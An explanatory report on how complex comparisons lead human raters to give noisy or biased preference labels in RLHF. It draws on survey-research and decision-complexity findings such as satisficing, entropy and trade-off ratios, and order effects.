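# How question complexity degrades the human feedback used to train AI values

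## How people's answers become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments. Developers show people two or more answers from a language model, ask which is better, and use their choices to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or good advice, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

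The results of training depend on the judgments people give. Some comparisons are easy, but others take a lot of mental work before a person reaches an answer they would stand by. Here, "question complexity" means how much of this work a question demands. Survey researchers have studied for decades how people answer demanding questions, and they have found that the mistakes are often biased in predictable directions. If the people who judge AI answers make the same kinds of mistake, models will learn from those mistakes. In this report, a *respondent* is someone who answers a survey, and a *rater* is someone who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation.

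### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether to tell a dying father his prognosis. Answer A is warm and vague, while Answer B is frank and detailed but contains one medical error. A rater reads the request and both answers, then says which is better. The record of that choice is a *preference label*.

Raters often get more than two options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, participants had five: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the method, developers often discard the extra detail before training and keep only which answer won. A rater who found B hopeless and a rater who wavered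 for two minutes before choosing A then produce the same label. The label is also purely relative, so the winner can still be a bad answer.

The next step is to fit a *reward model*, which predicts from the labels which answers people will prefer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for each pair of request and answer. The standard way to connect those numbers to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = e^r turns this into

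P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If r_A is 1.5 and r_B is 0.5, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose A. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction.

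When fitting the reward model, developers know the raters' choices and have to find the rewards. For every label they compute a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and they adjust the reward model to minimize the average penalty. With the gap of 1 above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label choosing A and 1.31 for a label choosing B. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the total penalty on that pair would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. Fitting therefore converts the split among raters into a gap between rewards. Nobody collects a hundred labels on every pair, so the reward model has to combine evidence from thousands of similar pairs.

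Developers then give the language model new requests, the model writes several answers to each, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that established this approach, used about 33,000 requests to train the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage. Raters don't have to read the answers in this stage, so any pattern in their earlier labels, good or bad, now shapes text that no person has judged. Some newer methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that questions about what the labels mean apply to these methods almost unchanged.

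*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions that the procedure depends on: each person has a preference about the answers, the task captures that preference, and pooling the labels recovers the truth when people disagree. The paper argues that these assumptions hold well for some labels and badly for others, and that developers have no tools for telling which labels are which.

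### What people still judge in 2026

Much training now uses other signals. A computer can check the answer to a math problem with a known solution, or test whether a program works, without a human rater. Where no such check exists, developers often have another AI model compare the answers. Developers also describe the behavior they want in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Many use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to grade each answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision for work that a computer cannot check.

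Price explains much of the shift from human to AI labels. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label at less than a cent. People still write the principles and some of the rubrics, establish the correct answers for the tests that measure progress, and supply preference labels, which leading laboratories guard as a competitive advantage.

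Research that Lambert cites found that the best mixture of human and AI labels sends a set of challenging comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. Laboratories publish little about their data, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they follow this advice. If they do, the comparisons people label are now harder on average than they were in 2022, and findings about hard questions matter more than the falling share of human labels would suggest. Poor human feedback on hard questions also affects AI judges to some extent, because they learned from text and labels that people produced.

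### Four steps from question to answer

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. The scheme comes from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, and *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applied it to the labeling of training data. The case of the dying father shows what a rater has to do at each step.

*Comprehension* means understanding the request, the two answers and the instruction. The word "better" is difficult because it could mean kinder, more accurate, or more useful to this particular son or daughter. Two careful raters can interpret it differently without ever finding out.

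*Retrieval* means bringing the relevant information to mind. A respondent mostly searches memory for facts about their own life. The rater needs some knowledge of the illness, and may also recall how their own family handled a death. A rater with no medical training knows nothing that would expose the error in B, so B seems more informative to them.

*Integration* means combining all this into a judgment. A rater who notices the error has to decide how serious it is, whether it could change the family's decision, and whether B's frankness makes up for it. The rater also has to decide whether A's vagueness is kind or evasive. Integration is probably the most laborious step for this item, and a rater who wants to save effort can cut it short and give a good-enough answer, which survey researchers call satisficing.

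*Mapping* means fitting the judgment to the options on the screen. The rater can't choose "B, once somebody corrects the mistake", so they choose "B slightly better". The developer reduces that to a win for B, which trains the reward model to slightly favor answers like B, including the medical error.

People do not always take the steps of answering a question in order. Eckman and colleagues note that reading the options can lead someone to reinterpret the question. The label records only the final choice, so a vote for A looks the same whether the rater noticed an error in B, values gentleness, or never finished reading B.

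### How labeling differs from a survey

Surveys and the labeling tasks used to collect human feedback look much alike on the screen. Both present a series of questions with closed answer choices, and both can ask for facts (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or opinions (which reply is more helpful?). They also differ in ways that determine how far survey findings apply to labeling.

A survey asks many different questions and stops when they run out, whereas a rater does nearly the same task again and again, often until they choose to quit. Practice might make raters better at it, or boredom might make them worse, so results from long questionnaires can only suggest how rating quality changes over time. Surveys also mostly ask people about themselves, while raters mostly judge something outside themselves. Preference labels are a borderline case, because which of two answers is better is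 often a matter of the rater's own opinion, and survey researchers have found that answers to opinion questions are the easiest to sway.

Surveys and labeling projects also differ in purpose. A survey that asks a sample of American adults whether they have health insurance estimates the percentage of all American adults who do. A developer collecting labels wants to predict choices about requests that nobody has written yet, not to learn what share of the public would pick answer A in the case of the dying father. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, judge a survey estimate by whether it is unbiased and a trained model by how well it performs on new cases. They add that large labeling projects typically collect only about three labels per item, whereas a survey puts each question to its whole sample.

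This last difference makes errors harder to repair. A pollster who learns that a certain wording inflates a figure by five points can subtract five points. A reward model has no single figure to correct, because a habit shared by many raters affects its predictions wherever similar features appear.

Labeling and surveys both need accurate answers from a suitable range of people. Getting a suitable mix of people would be difficult even if every question were easy. Of the workers who labeled data for InstructGPT, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, and a different group might have preferred different answers. Eckman and colleagues argue that the survey literature should help with accuracy, but they offer most of their parallels between surveys and labeling as hypotheses and say that few researchers have tested them on raters.

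### Random and systematic error

Averaging many scores reduces *random error*, which is as often too high as too low, but not *systematic error*, which leans one way. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7, and each score is randomly off by about 1.5 points. The average of 100 scores will typically be off by only 0.15, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. If the raters also give every warm answer half a point too much, the average score for warm answers will be about half a point too high, whether it is based on 100 scores or 10,000.

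The dying-father item can produce both. A rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error. Raters without medical training who all miss the mistake in B make a systematic one, because every miss favors B, and hiring more such raters only makes the wrong result look more certain. In paired comparisons random slips pull the split toward half and half without changing which answer leads, provided that fewer than half the labels are slips. (Slips that cluster on one kind of question can still distort the reward.)

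Asking raters to repeat a comparison can show where their judgments vary, but it misses mistakes they make every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they favored the same answer 68% of the time. The sample is small, but that is a lot of inconsistency, and it was greatest when raters judged an answer "slightly better." A rater who overlooks a medical error the first time will probably overlook it again, and so will count as consistent.

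Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are low-noise and high-bias. This may well be right as a comparison, since one AI judge repeats its own quirks in every label, while a crowd of people has many different ones. But human labels can also be biased when people share a weakness, as one would expect on hard questions.

### The call to study the people who answer

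In 2019 few people in AI safety were working on this. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that a system that learns values by asking questions inherits the weaknesses of whoever answers, and that only experiments on people could show how serious those weaknesses are. They proposed experiments in which people would play the part of the AI, so the research would not have to wait for better machines.

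They gave four reasons why a direct answer may be wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They may lack the knowledge they need, as most raters would with the medical error. Some questions need more thought than a person can give them in the time available. And the correct answer can depend on the community, which is plausible for the question of what to tell a dying man.

Calling an answer wrong requires a standard. Irving and Askell used the answer a person would give after escaping their biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They recognized the weak point in this standard and cited the economist Robert Sugden's objection that people are not perfectly rational beings inside an error-prone shell. If a person has no settled preference beneath their errors, there may be no right answer to compare their label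 with.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took up the subject in 2025 in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda for The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. Under the heading of systematic human error, *Cognitive Science* credits Irving and Askell for the ideas behind its list of problems and covers how to keep raters' limited attention, biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots out of the training signal. It handles Sugden's objection by assuming that every output has a quality that somebody could in theory know. That assumption is reasonable for the medical error in answer B, but much less obviously true of whether the father should hear the prognosis.

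Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues go further in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal led by institute staff. They state as fact that the distortions psychologists have found in human judgment "contaminate" the feedback used to train production AI systems. They cite general reviews of psychology, which show that people make such errors but not how often raters do. They also concede that researchers have seldom applied that literature to judgments of open-ended text.

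The institute's fullest statement is *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving. It names five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning (thinking through what would have happened otherwise), and answers that raters lack the expertise to verify. Harder questions plausibly worsen most of these. Contested values are the exception, because two raters with unlimited time and full medical knowledge could still disagree about what to tell the father without either being mistaken.

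## What makes a question hard to answer

A question's complexity is the mental work it takes to reach an answer one would stand by. Enke and Shubatt (2023) define a closely related concept from economics in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, where the complexity of a decision is the difficulty of identifying the option one prefers. Comparing two AI answers can be hard because of the wording of the question, the length of the answers, the number of options, the trade-offs between them, or knowledge the person doesn't have. Most hard items combine several of these.

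### Where the work comes from

The first source of difficulty is wording, because a rater has to work out what a question means before answering it. Many labeling projects give raters little help with this. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that preference protocols tend to leave the criteria vague, especially when the raters are experts. Project organizers often think they shouldn't tell an expert which factors count, and they expect the reward model to learn those factors from the expert's choices.

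Long responses take more work to compare, even when every sentence is clear. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test language models, raters described a comparison task as "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming when the responses were very long. The researchers kept that part of the study small because the work was so demanding. Across this subject, the comparisons most worth studying are also the hardest to collect.

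More options require more comparisons. A rater who compares every pair makes one comparison for two answers and six for four. Enke and Shubatt found that people made more mistakes and felt less sure of themselves when choosing among three to five lotteries instead of two. Adding criteria can have a similar effect. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), eighteen participants compared pairs of images by moving a slider for each criterion. Seeing all six criteria at once tired them, and they were more engaged when they saw three at a time.

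A rater who fully understands both answers about the dying father still faces a trade-off between frankness and warmth.

When raters lack expertise, extra effort may not help. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists long factual answers, advanced code and math as areas where even choosing the better of two responses is hard. A rater who doesn't know the programming language can study the code for an hour and still not know whether it works. Raters may also not notice that a question is hard, which makes the problem worse. Those who miss the medical error in Answer B will probably find that comparison easy.

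How hard a question feels is only a rough guide to how hard it is. When Enke and Shubatt gave people lottery problems with a known right answer, participants chose wrongly 27% of the time on average but estimated their own chance of error at 18%. They tended to be less sure on the problems that people got wrong more often (a correlation of 0.49), so asking raters how sure they are gives some indication of a question's difficulty.

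### One word, two readings

Suppose a hundred requests resemble the case of the dying father, each with a gentle answer and a frank one, and raters are told to pick the more helpful. One rater takes "helpful" to mean comforting and always picks the gentle answer, while another takes it to mean informative and always picks the frank one. They disagree on all hundred items, but asking each to repeat the task would not reveal the problem, because each is consistent. A reward model trained on their labels would learn that gentle and frank answers are equally good, although neither rater believes this.

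These two people may have the same values. If the developer had asked separately which answer was kinder and which was more informative, the two might have agreed on both. A clearer question would remove this kind of disagreement, but not a real difference of opinion.

Raters and developers can also mean different things by "helpful." *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared the plans that people preferred for solving math and trivia questions with the plans that actually helped users. Preferences predicted helpfulness poorly, whether it was measured by accuracy, speed or a combination of the two. A rater asked for the more helpful plan may pick the one that looks more helpful, while the developer wants the one that works.

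Some researchers try to correct for differences between annotators after collecting the labels. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) had clinicians judge ambiguous cases in mental health care, and the researchers suspected that some clinicians were stricter than others. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each clinician an offset and a slope, and limits both so that they can't explain away contradictory answers. This may correct for strictness, but it would not fix labels from someone who had answered a different question.

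Asking for comparisons instead of scores helps with one part of the problem. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality and found that raters used the scoring scale very differently. The average score ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme scores (ones and fives) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid these differences because they don't use the scale, and the raters' rankings agreed more closely when they compared than when they scored. But the two raters in the example above were already comparing, and they still disagreed about "helpful".

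Survey researchers deal with ambiguous wording before the survey starts. In *cognitive interviewing*, an interviewer asks a few people to answer a draft question while thinking aloud, or to restate it in their own words, and the researchers rewrite the question where people interpret it differently. According to Eckman and colleagues, survey teams can spend weeks or months drafting and testing questions this way. Two interviews might have exposed the double meaning of "helpful". Eckman and colleagues also pass on simpler rules. Questions should be written at an eighth-grade reading level or below, avoid ambiguous terms, and include any definitions in their text, because respondents rarely open a link to read one. The labeling screen for InstructGPT put extra information on three of its questions behind links or pop-up text.

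This advice has not been tested on raters. Eckman and colleagues suspect that plain wording would improve labels but know of no research that has checked. They also note that a developer can simplify the instructions but not the answers that raters have to judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* recommends giving raters clear rubrics for judging citations, but this is also untested.

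A definition that takes effort to remember and apply makes a question more complex, which can offset some of the clarity the definition adds. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained participants to judge behavior by a precise standard, such as regret, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best available. In one version, participants learned a standard and then had to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. Training in regret did not shift participants' choices there. They reported more trouble focusing on their standard than people taught a simpler one, even though they were more inclined to agree with it. The researchers hypothesize that mental load was the cause, which is plausible.

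### Hard, close and contested

Two answers can be about equally good without being hard to compare, but people often call such comparisons difficult. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) defines difficulty this way. It ranks pairs of answers by the gap between the scores an AI judge gave them and counts the smallest gaps as the most difficult. In one of its smallest-gap pairs, both answers scored 7, and one of them was "I'm doing well, thank you for asking!" A rater doesn't need to think hard about that pair, because a random choice would be as good as a careful one.

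Complex questions are easy to confuse with questions whose answers are close in quality, because both produce inconsistent labels. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts comparing long research answers agreed less when the systems were close in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers narrowed the comparison to one strong, one middling and one weak system. Mistakes on complex comparisons can do more harm than mixing up two nearly equal answers, because the evaluator may choose a much worse answer.

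*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference data sets seldom let raters report a near tie, because a tie seems to carry no useful information. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, which did allow ties, some raters never declared one, while one rater did so in about a quarter of comparisons. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, and some of their ties probably hid differences that they would have found by looking longer.

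Questions on which informed people disagree pose a different difficulty. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two preference data sets and sorted them by cause. Some were about taste, and others were about whether the model should have refused the request. In others, an answer contained an error that was hard to detect or that raters could weigh differently. Careful, knowledgeable raters would still disagree about taste and refusals, but a rater who misses an error has not found the answer they would stand by. This distinction is hard to apply. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to the same examples, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

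Repeating a question helps distinguish disagreement from confusion. Someone with a firm view about refusals should give the same answer next week, while someone who found the comparison overwhelming may well switch. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gave the same people moral choices repeatedly and found that their answers were less stable on more difficult scenarios. People also agreed with each other much less on the scenarios with unstable answers. A split vote on a moral question may therefore reflect both honest disagreement and people who haven't worked out what they think, and the vote alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

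### Entropy: complexity as uncertainty about the choice

Economists have tried to calculate complexity from the options themselves. In 1996 Swait and Adamowicz, in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, borrowed a measure from information theory called entropy:

H = −Σ P_i ln P_i

Here P_i is the probability that a person chooses option i, and the sum runs over all the options. If one option is certain to be chosen, H is 0. If all the options are equally likely, H is the natural logarithm of their number, or 0.69 for two options, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four. H rises with the number of options and falls when one is much more likely to be chosen than the others.

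Swait and Adamowicz then let entropy change how strongly people's choices respond to a real difference in value, which is called *choice sensitivity*. Written for two options with values v_A and v_B, their model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ(v_A − v_B)), where λ = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²).

The factor λ is the choice sensitivity, and the data determine θ₁ and θ₂. When λ is close to 0, people choose almost at random, whatever the options are worth. The Bradley-Terry model used for reward models omits this factor, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 for every pair.

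Pooling six surveys, on subjects from moose hunting to consumer loans, Swait and Adamowicz found that choices were most consistent at an entropy of about 1.0 and noisier on either side. They explained that people try harder as a task gets more complex, until they give up and simplify. Three years later, in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz analyzed ten data sets and detected an effect of entropy in eight. This time the pattern was reversed, with the noisiest choices at intermediate entropy and more consistent ones at both ends. They had expected this too, reasoning that options with very high entropy are nearly equal in value and so leave little to get wrong.

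The 1996 and 1999 versions used partly different data sets and calculated the probabilities differently. The 1996 version gave every attribute the same weight, while the 1999 version estimated the weights from the choices. Still, a measure whose results can reverse depending on such details is an unreliable guide to what people find hard.

Entropy has a more basic flaw as a measure of difficulty for preference labels. With only two answers, it depends only on the probability of choosing A, which in this model depends only on the gap in value between the answers. Entropy therefore measures how close the two answers are in value, and two equally good replies get the highest possible score even when the question is as simple as "how are you?" With more than two answers, entropy can also reflect the extra options.

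### An index built from mistakes

To separate complexity from closeness, researchers need to know when people are wrong, and they can't know that if they only ask what people like. Enke and Shubatt therefore first asked a question with a right answer, which was which lottery would pay more on average if a computer ran it many times. They gave 2,220 such problems to 1,148 people, with a possible $10 bonus for a correct answer, and calculated which features of a problem predicted mistakes. From this they built an index that estimates the error rate for any lottery problem from its features.

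The most important feature was "excess dissimilarity," which measures how much the two lotteries differ in their strengths and weaknesses. It is calculated by lining up their outcomes from worst to best, adding up the gaps between them weighted by probability, and subtracting the difference in average payout.

In their example, a lottery pays $20 with an 80% chance, so it is worth $16 on average. One alternative pays $21 with a 70% chance, and another pays $70 with a 21% chance. Both alternatives are worth $14.70 on average, $1.30 less than the first lottery. The excess dissimilarity is 1.4 against the $21 lottery and 21 against the $70 lottery. The $21 lottery is easy to reject because it offers only one dollar more for a visibly worse chance. Judging the $70 lottery means weighing a much bigger prize against a much smaller chance.

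Enke and Shubatt then applied the index to about a million decisions in 11,000 problems where people simply chose the lottery they wanted. Most of these data came from an earlier experiment in which people faced each problem five times in a row. The correlation between the index and the share of people who changed their answer at least once was 0.56, and that share rose by 35 percentage points from the simplest problems to the most complex. The index also did much better than closeness in value, as the share of variation explained by each measure shows:

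| What the measure has to explain | Index of complexity | Gap in average payout | Gap in estimated personal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People changing their answer | 30% | 2% | 3% |
| Choices that go against estimated personal value | 36% | 11% | 20% |
| People's own uncertainty | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The gap in average payout is a small part of the index, but controlling for it barely changed the index's correlation with inconsistency. The true inconsistency was probably higher than measured, because people who are asked the same question five times in a row can easily repeat their earlier answers from memory.

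The errors were almost entirely noise. People did not avoid complicated lotteries or seek them out. They chose a complicated lottery too rarely when it was the better option and too often when it was the worse one, so complexity pulled choices toward an even split. (Noise that is greater on some items than on others can still bias a reward fitted to the choices.)

### A ratio for trade-offs

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, turned the same insight into a formula that works for anything with several measurable qualities. The ease of comparing options x and y increases with the ratio

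|v_x − v_y| / d(x, y).

The numerator of the ratio is the difference in total value between x and y. The denominator is their dissimilarity, which is the sum of the absolute differences on each quality, weighted by importance. If x is at least as good as y on every quality, no differences cancel out, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the ratio is 1, its maximum. Every trade-off lowers the ratio, because opposing differences cancel in the numerator but not in the denominator.

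Suppose an expert scores AI answers out of ten for accuracy, clarity and warmth, weighted equally. In one pair, the answers score (7,6,6) and (5,6,6), for totals of 19 and 17. They differ only by two points of accuracy, so the ratio of the difference in totals to the sum of the individual differences is 2/2 = 1. In another pair, the answers score (9,3,7) and (4,8,5), which give the same totals. The first answer is five points better on accuracy and two points better on warmth, but five points worse on clarity, so the ratio is 2/(5 + 5 + 2) = 1/6. To judge this pair correctly, a rater has to notice that the differences in accuracy and clarity cancel out, and then choose the warmer answer.

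If the rewards equaled these totals, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that 88% of raters choose the better answer in each pair, and entropy would be 0.37 for both. But Shubatt and Yang's theory predicts more mistakes on the pair with more trade-offs.

They tested this by having participants choose between two phone plans for a customer whose usage they knew. Participants could earn more by picking the cheaper plan. Each plan had two to four kinds of charge, such as a monthly fee and a price for data. Across 662 problems, people picked the more expensive plan about 5% of the time when the ratio was near 1 and about five times as often when it was lowest. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for the difference in cost. It also appeared with lotteries and with payments at different dates, although there the researchers had to estimate what people wanted before they could call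 a choice a mistake.

The formula assumes that dissimilarity behaves like distance on a map, where the direct route from x to z is never longer than the route through y. If x and y are easy to compare, and so are y and z, then x and z cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) states this assumption and shows how to test it. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) suggests a different formula, which divides distance by the gap in value plus a constant, so that the measure stays finite when two outcomes are worth the same.

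### From phone plans to long answers

Trade-offs probably make AI answers hard to compare too, because the effect appeared with three quite different kinds of choice and raters have to balance qualities against one another. But an AI answer doesn't come with scores for accuracy and warmth the way a phone plan comes with listed charges. The rater has to read the answer, decide which qualities matter and estimate each one before weighing them. Of the four steps from question to answer, the ratio describes integration, and it applies only once comprehension and retrieval are done.

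A comparison that should be easy can still be hard for raters who lack the relevant expertise. If the medical error in Answer B from the case of the dying father were corrected and nothing else changed, the new version would be better on accuracy and equal on everything else. The ratio would be 1, and the comparison should be as easy as possible, but raters without medical training would have to guess which version was better.

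The weights also differ between raters. In the phone experiment, everyone knew the customer's usage, so there was one correct way to add up the charges, but raters bring their own priorities. A rater who doesn't care about clarity would reduce the scores (9,3,7) and (4,8,5) to (9,7) and (4,5), a pair with no trade-off and a ratio of 1. The same two answers can be hard for a rater who cares about every quality and trivial for one who cares about only one. Complexity therefore depends on both the rater and the item, and an average for the item can hide this.

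The ratio probably accounts for trade-offs but omits much of what makes long answers difficult. Testing it on preference labels would be fairly simple. Experts could score a set of answers on several qualities, and researchers could then check whether raters change their minds more often on pairs with a low ratio. Projects that already grade answers with rubrics have much of the necessary data.

### What researchers measure in preference data

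Recent attempts to measure how hard rating tasks are mostly look at how raters behave. Response time is the most obvious measure, and transport researchers have tried it. Chen, Chorus and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of task complexity and time pressure on activity-travel choices*, asked people to choose among two to four plans for a day's activities and travel. They found that choices became more random as decision time increased, and that decision time predicted choices better than the number of options did. They also listed other factors that could make a decision slow or fast, including how similar the options were and whether one was clearly best. Habit matters too, since people who always drive to work don't need to think about how to get there.

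*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) examined both decision time and disagreement. Three trained raters judged whether conversations met the criteria of an educational rubric, and they split two to one in 10% of 2,100 decisions. They typically took about four seconds, but the slowest rater took more than twice as long as the fastest, so the researchers adjusted for each person's usual pace. Slow decisions and split votes tended to go together, though some unanimous decisions also took effort. In *PhyGround* (2026), raters judged whether AI-generated videos obeyed the laws of physics. They spent longest on the videos they disagreed about most but were no more likely to skip them.

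Other researchers interpret the same signals differently. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times, agreement between raters and strength ratings to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer. Under this approach, a slow choice indicates a weak preference, whereas Chen and colleagues would take it as a sign of a complex task. Both can be true of the same data, and response time alone doesn't distinguish between them.

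How raters read may be more informative than how long they take. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters moved between the prompt and the two responses. Long, looping paths were associated with disagreement, and re-reading with agreement. If this finding holds up, going back to check something differs from moving back and forth without deciding, although both take time.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored preference data sets by the difficulty of the prompt, which can be a poor measure of how hard it is to compare the answers. A very hard math problem makes for an easy comparison if one of the two answers is blank, and a simple request for a birthday message can produce two answers that are hard to choose between.

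Inconsistency comes closest to what Enke and Shubatt measured. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* searched existing data sets for cases where one rater had scored very similar items at least 15 points apart, and found that typical raters did this routinely. Developers can discard the unreliable labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that raters often reversed their "slightly better" judgments, so it tested its models only on pairs that people had called "much better". This makes the test cleaner but leaves out comparisons where raters struggled, so a model could do well on it and still be useless on hard questions.

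*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that when raters have limited attention, the probabilities of their choices cannot separate the true reward from the attention they paid and the answers they lean toward by default, however many choices a developer collects. If raters split evenly between two answers, the answers could be equally good, or one could be good and the other bad, with nobody having had the energy to tell them apart. One way to find out is to give some raters much more time or an expert's help, which should reduce the disagreement if complexity caused it but not if the answers are equally good.

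## Shortcuts that save effort

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of *satisficing*, or settling for a good-enough answer to save effort, in 1956. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick built a theory of how people answer questionnaires around it. In Enke and Shubatt's lottery experiments, difficulty mostly produced noise. Satisficing is more worrying for anyone who trains a model on people's choices, because several of the shortcuts bias answers in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

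Krosnick distinguished two forms of satisficing. In *weak satisficing*, people go through all four steps from question to answer, but carelessly. They recall only part of what they know, or look only for reasons to accept the option in front of them. In *strong satisficing*, they skip retrieval and integration and pick something that looks reasonable. In the dying father case, a rater who reads the gentle Answer A, likes it and then skims the frank Answer B is satisficing weakly, while a rater who clicks A without reading either is satisficing strongly.

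According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as people's ability and motivation increase. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give his formula:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / (a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation))

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. Because difficulty is divided by ability and motivation, it raises the chance of satisficing most when those are low. Suppose all the weights are 1 and difficulty doubles from 2 to 4. If a person's ability times motivation is 20, the chance of satisficing rises from 10% to 20%. If it is 10, the chance rises from 20% to 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, since motivation has no established units and the formula can give a "probability" above 1. Researchers can test whether each factor changes satisficing in the predicted direction, and whether the factors strengthen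 one another's effects.

If the formula is roughly right, a developer who sends the hardest comparisons to people needs more capable or more motivated raters just to keep satisficing from increasing.

### Taking the first acceptable option

Someone looking for an acceptable answer can stop at the first one they find. An experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, shows how much this can affect answers. Interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. The card listed the qualities in the standard order for 905 people and in reverse order for 446.

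Good manners was chosen by 26% of people when it came first, on the standard card, but by only 10% when it came last, on the reversed card. The share choosing honesty fell from 66% to 48% when it moved from third place to eleventh, while the share choosing being considerate rose from 25% to 40% when it moved from eleventh to third. The effects were generally larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, as the theory predicts. The groups were not perfectly random, since people who got the standard card had more education, but this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

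People may favor early items because they satisfice, stopping at the first acceptable one. Another possible explanation is that they think harder about the first few items, while their minds are still uncluttered, and then judge the later ones against them.

Raters usually choose between two answers, and the order of options matters much less with two than with thirteen. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analyzed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls, each of which gave half the respondents the options in one order and half in the other. On average, an option gained about 2 percentage points from coming last, and only about a fifth of the experiments showed a statistically significant effect. People tend to favor the last option when they hear a list, because it is still fresh in their minds,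 and the first when they read one.

This is also some of the most direct evidence that difficulty matters. Holbrook and colleagues scored how hard each question was to understand from the number of sentences, their length and the length of the words. Harder questions had larger order effects. The relationship was strong among people with no college education and close to zero among those with at least some college. Krosnick predicted this kind of interaction between difficulty and ability. But the score doesn't measure difficulty that comes from trade-offs or missing expertise.

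In preference labels, this shortcut would give extra wins to whichever answer the rater reads first. If one model's answers always appear on the left, the reward model will learn to favor that model's style. Developers can randomize the order, as Holbrook and colleagues recommend for surveys. The shortcut then favors neither model, but it still pulls the vote toward an even split.

### Agreeing, rating everything alike and guessing

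Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. In labeling, this habit would affect yes-or-no questions such as "Does the answer follow the user's instructions?" but not choices between two answers, which offer no statement to agree with. Raters with this habit would pass too many answers. The pass rate would rise most for bad answers, since good ones should pass anyway.

Giving every item the same rating is easier to see in the data. In the 1980 General Social Survey, about 470 people rated the same 13 qualities of children from "not important at all" to "extremely important". Krosnick and Alwin (1987) found in *Satisficing* that almost 10% rated all 13 alike, and another 11% rated all but one or two alike. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25). Parents, who presumably cared more about the topic, did not vary their ratings more than others,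 which counts against the claim that motivated people take fewer shortcuts.

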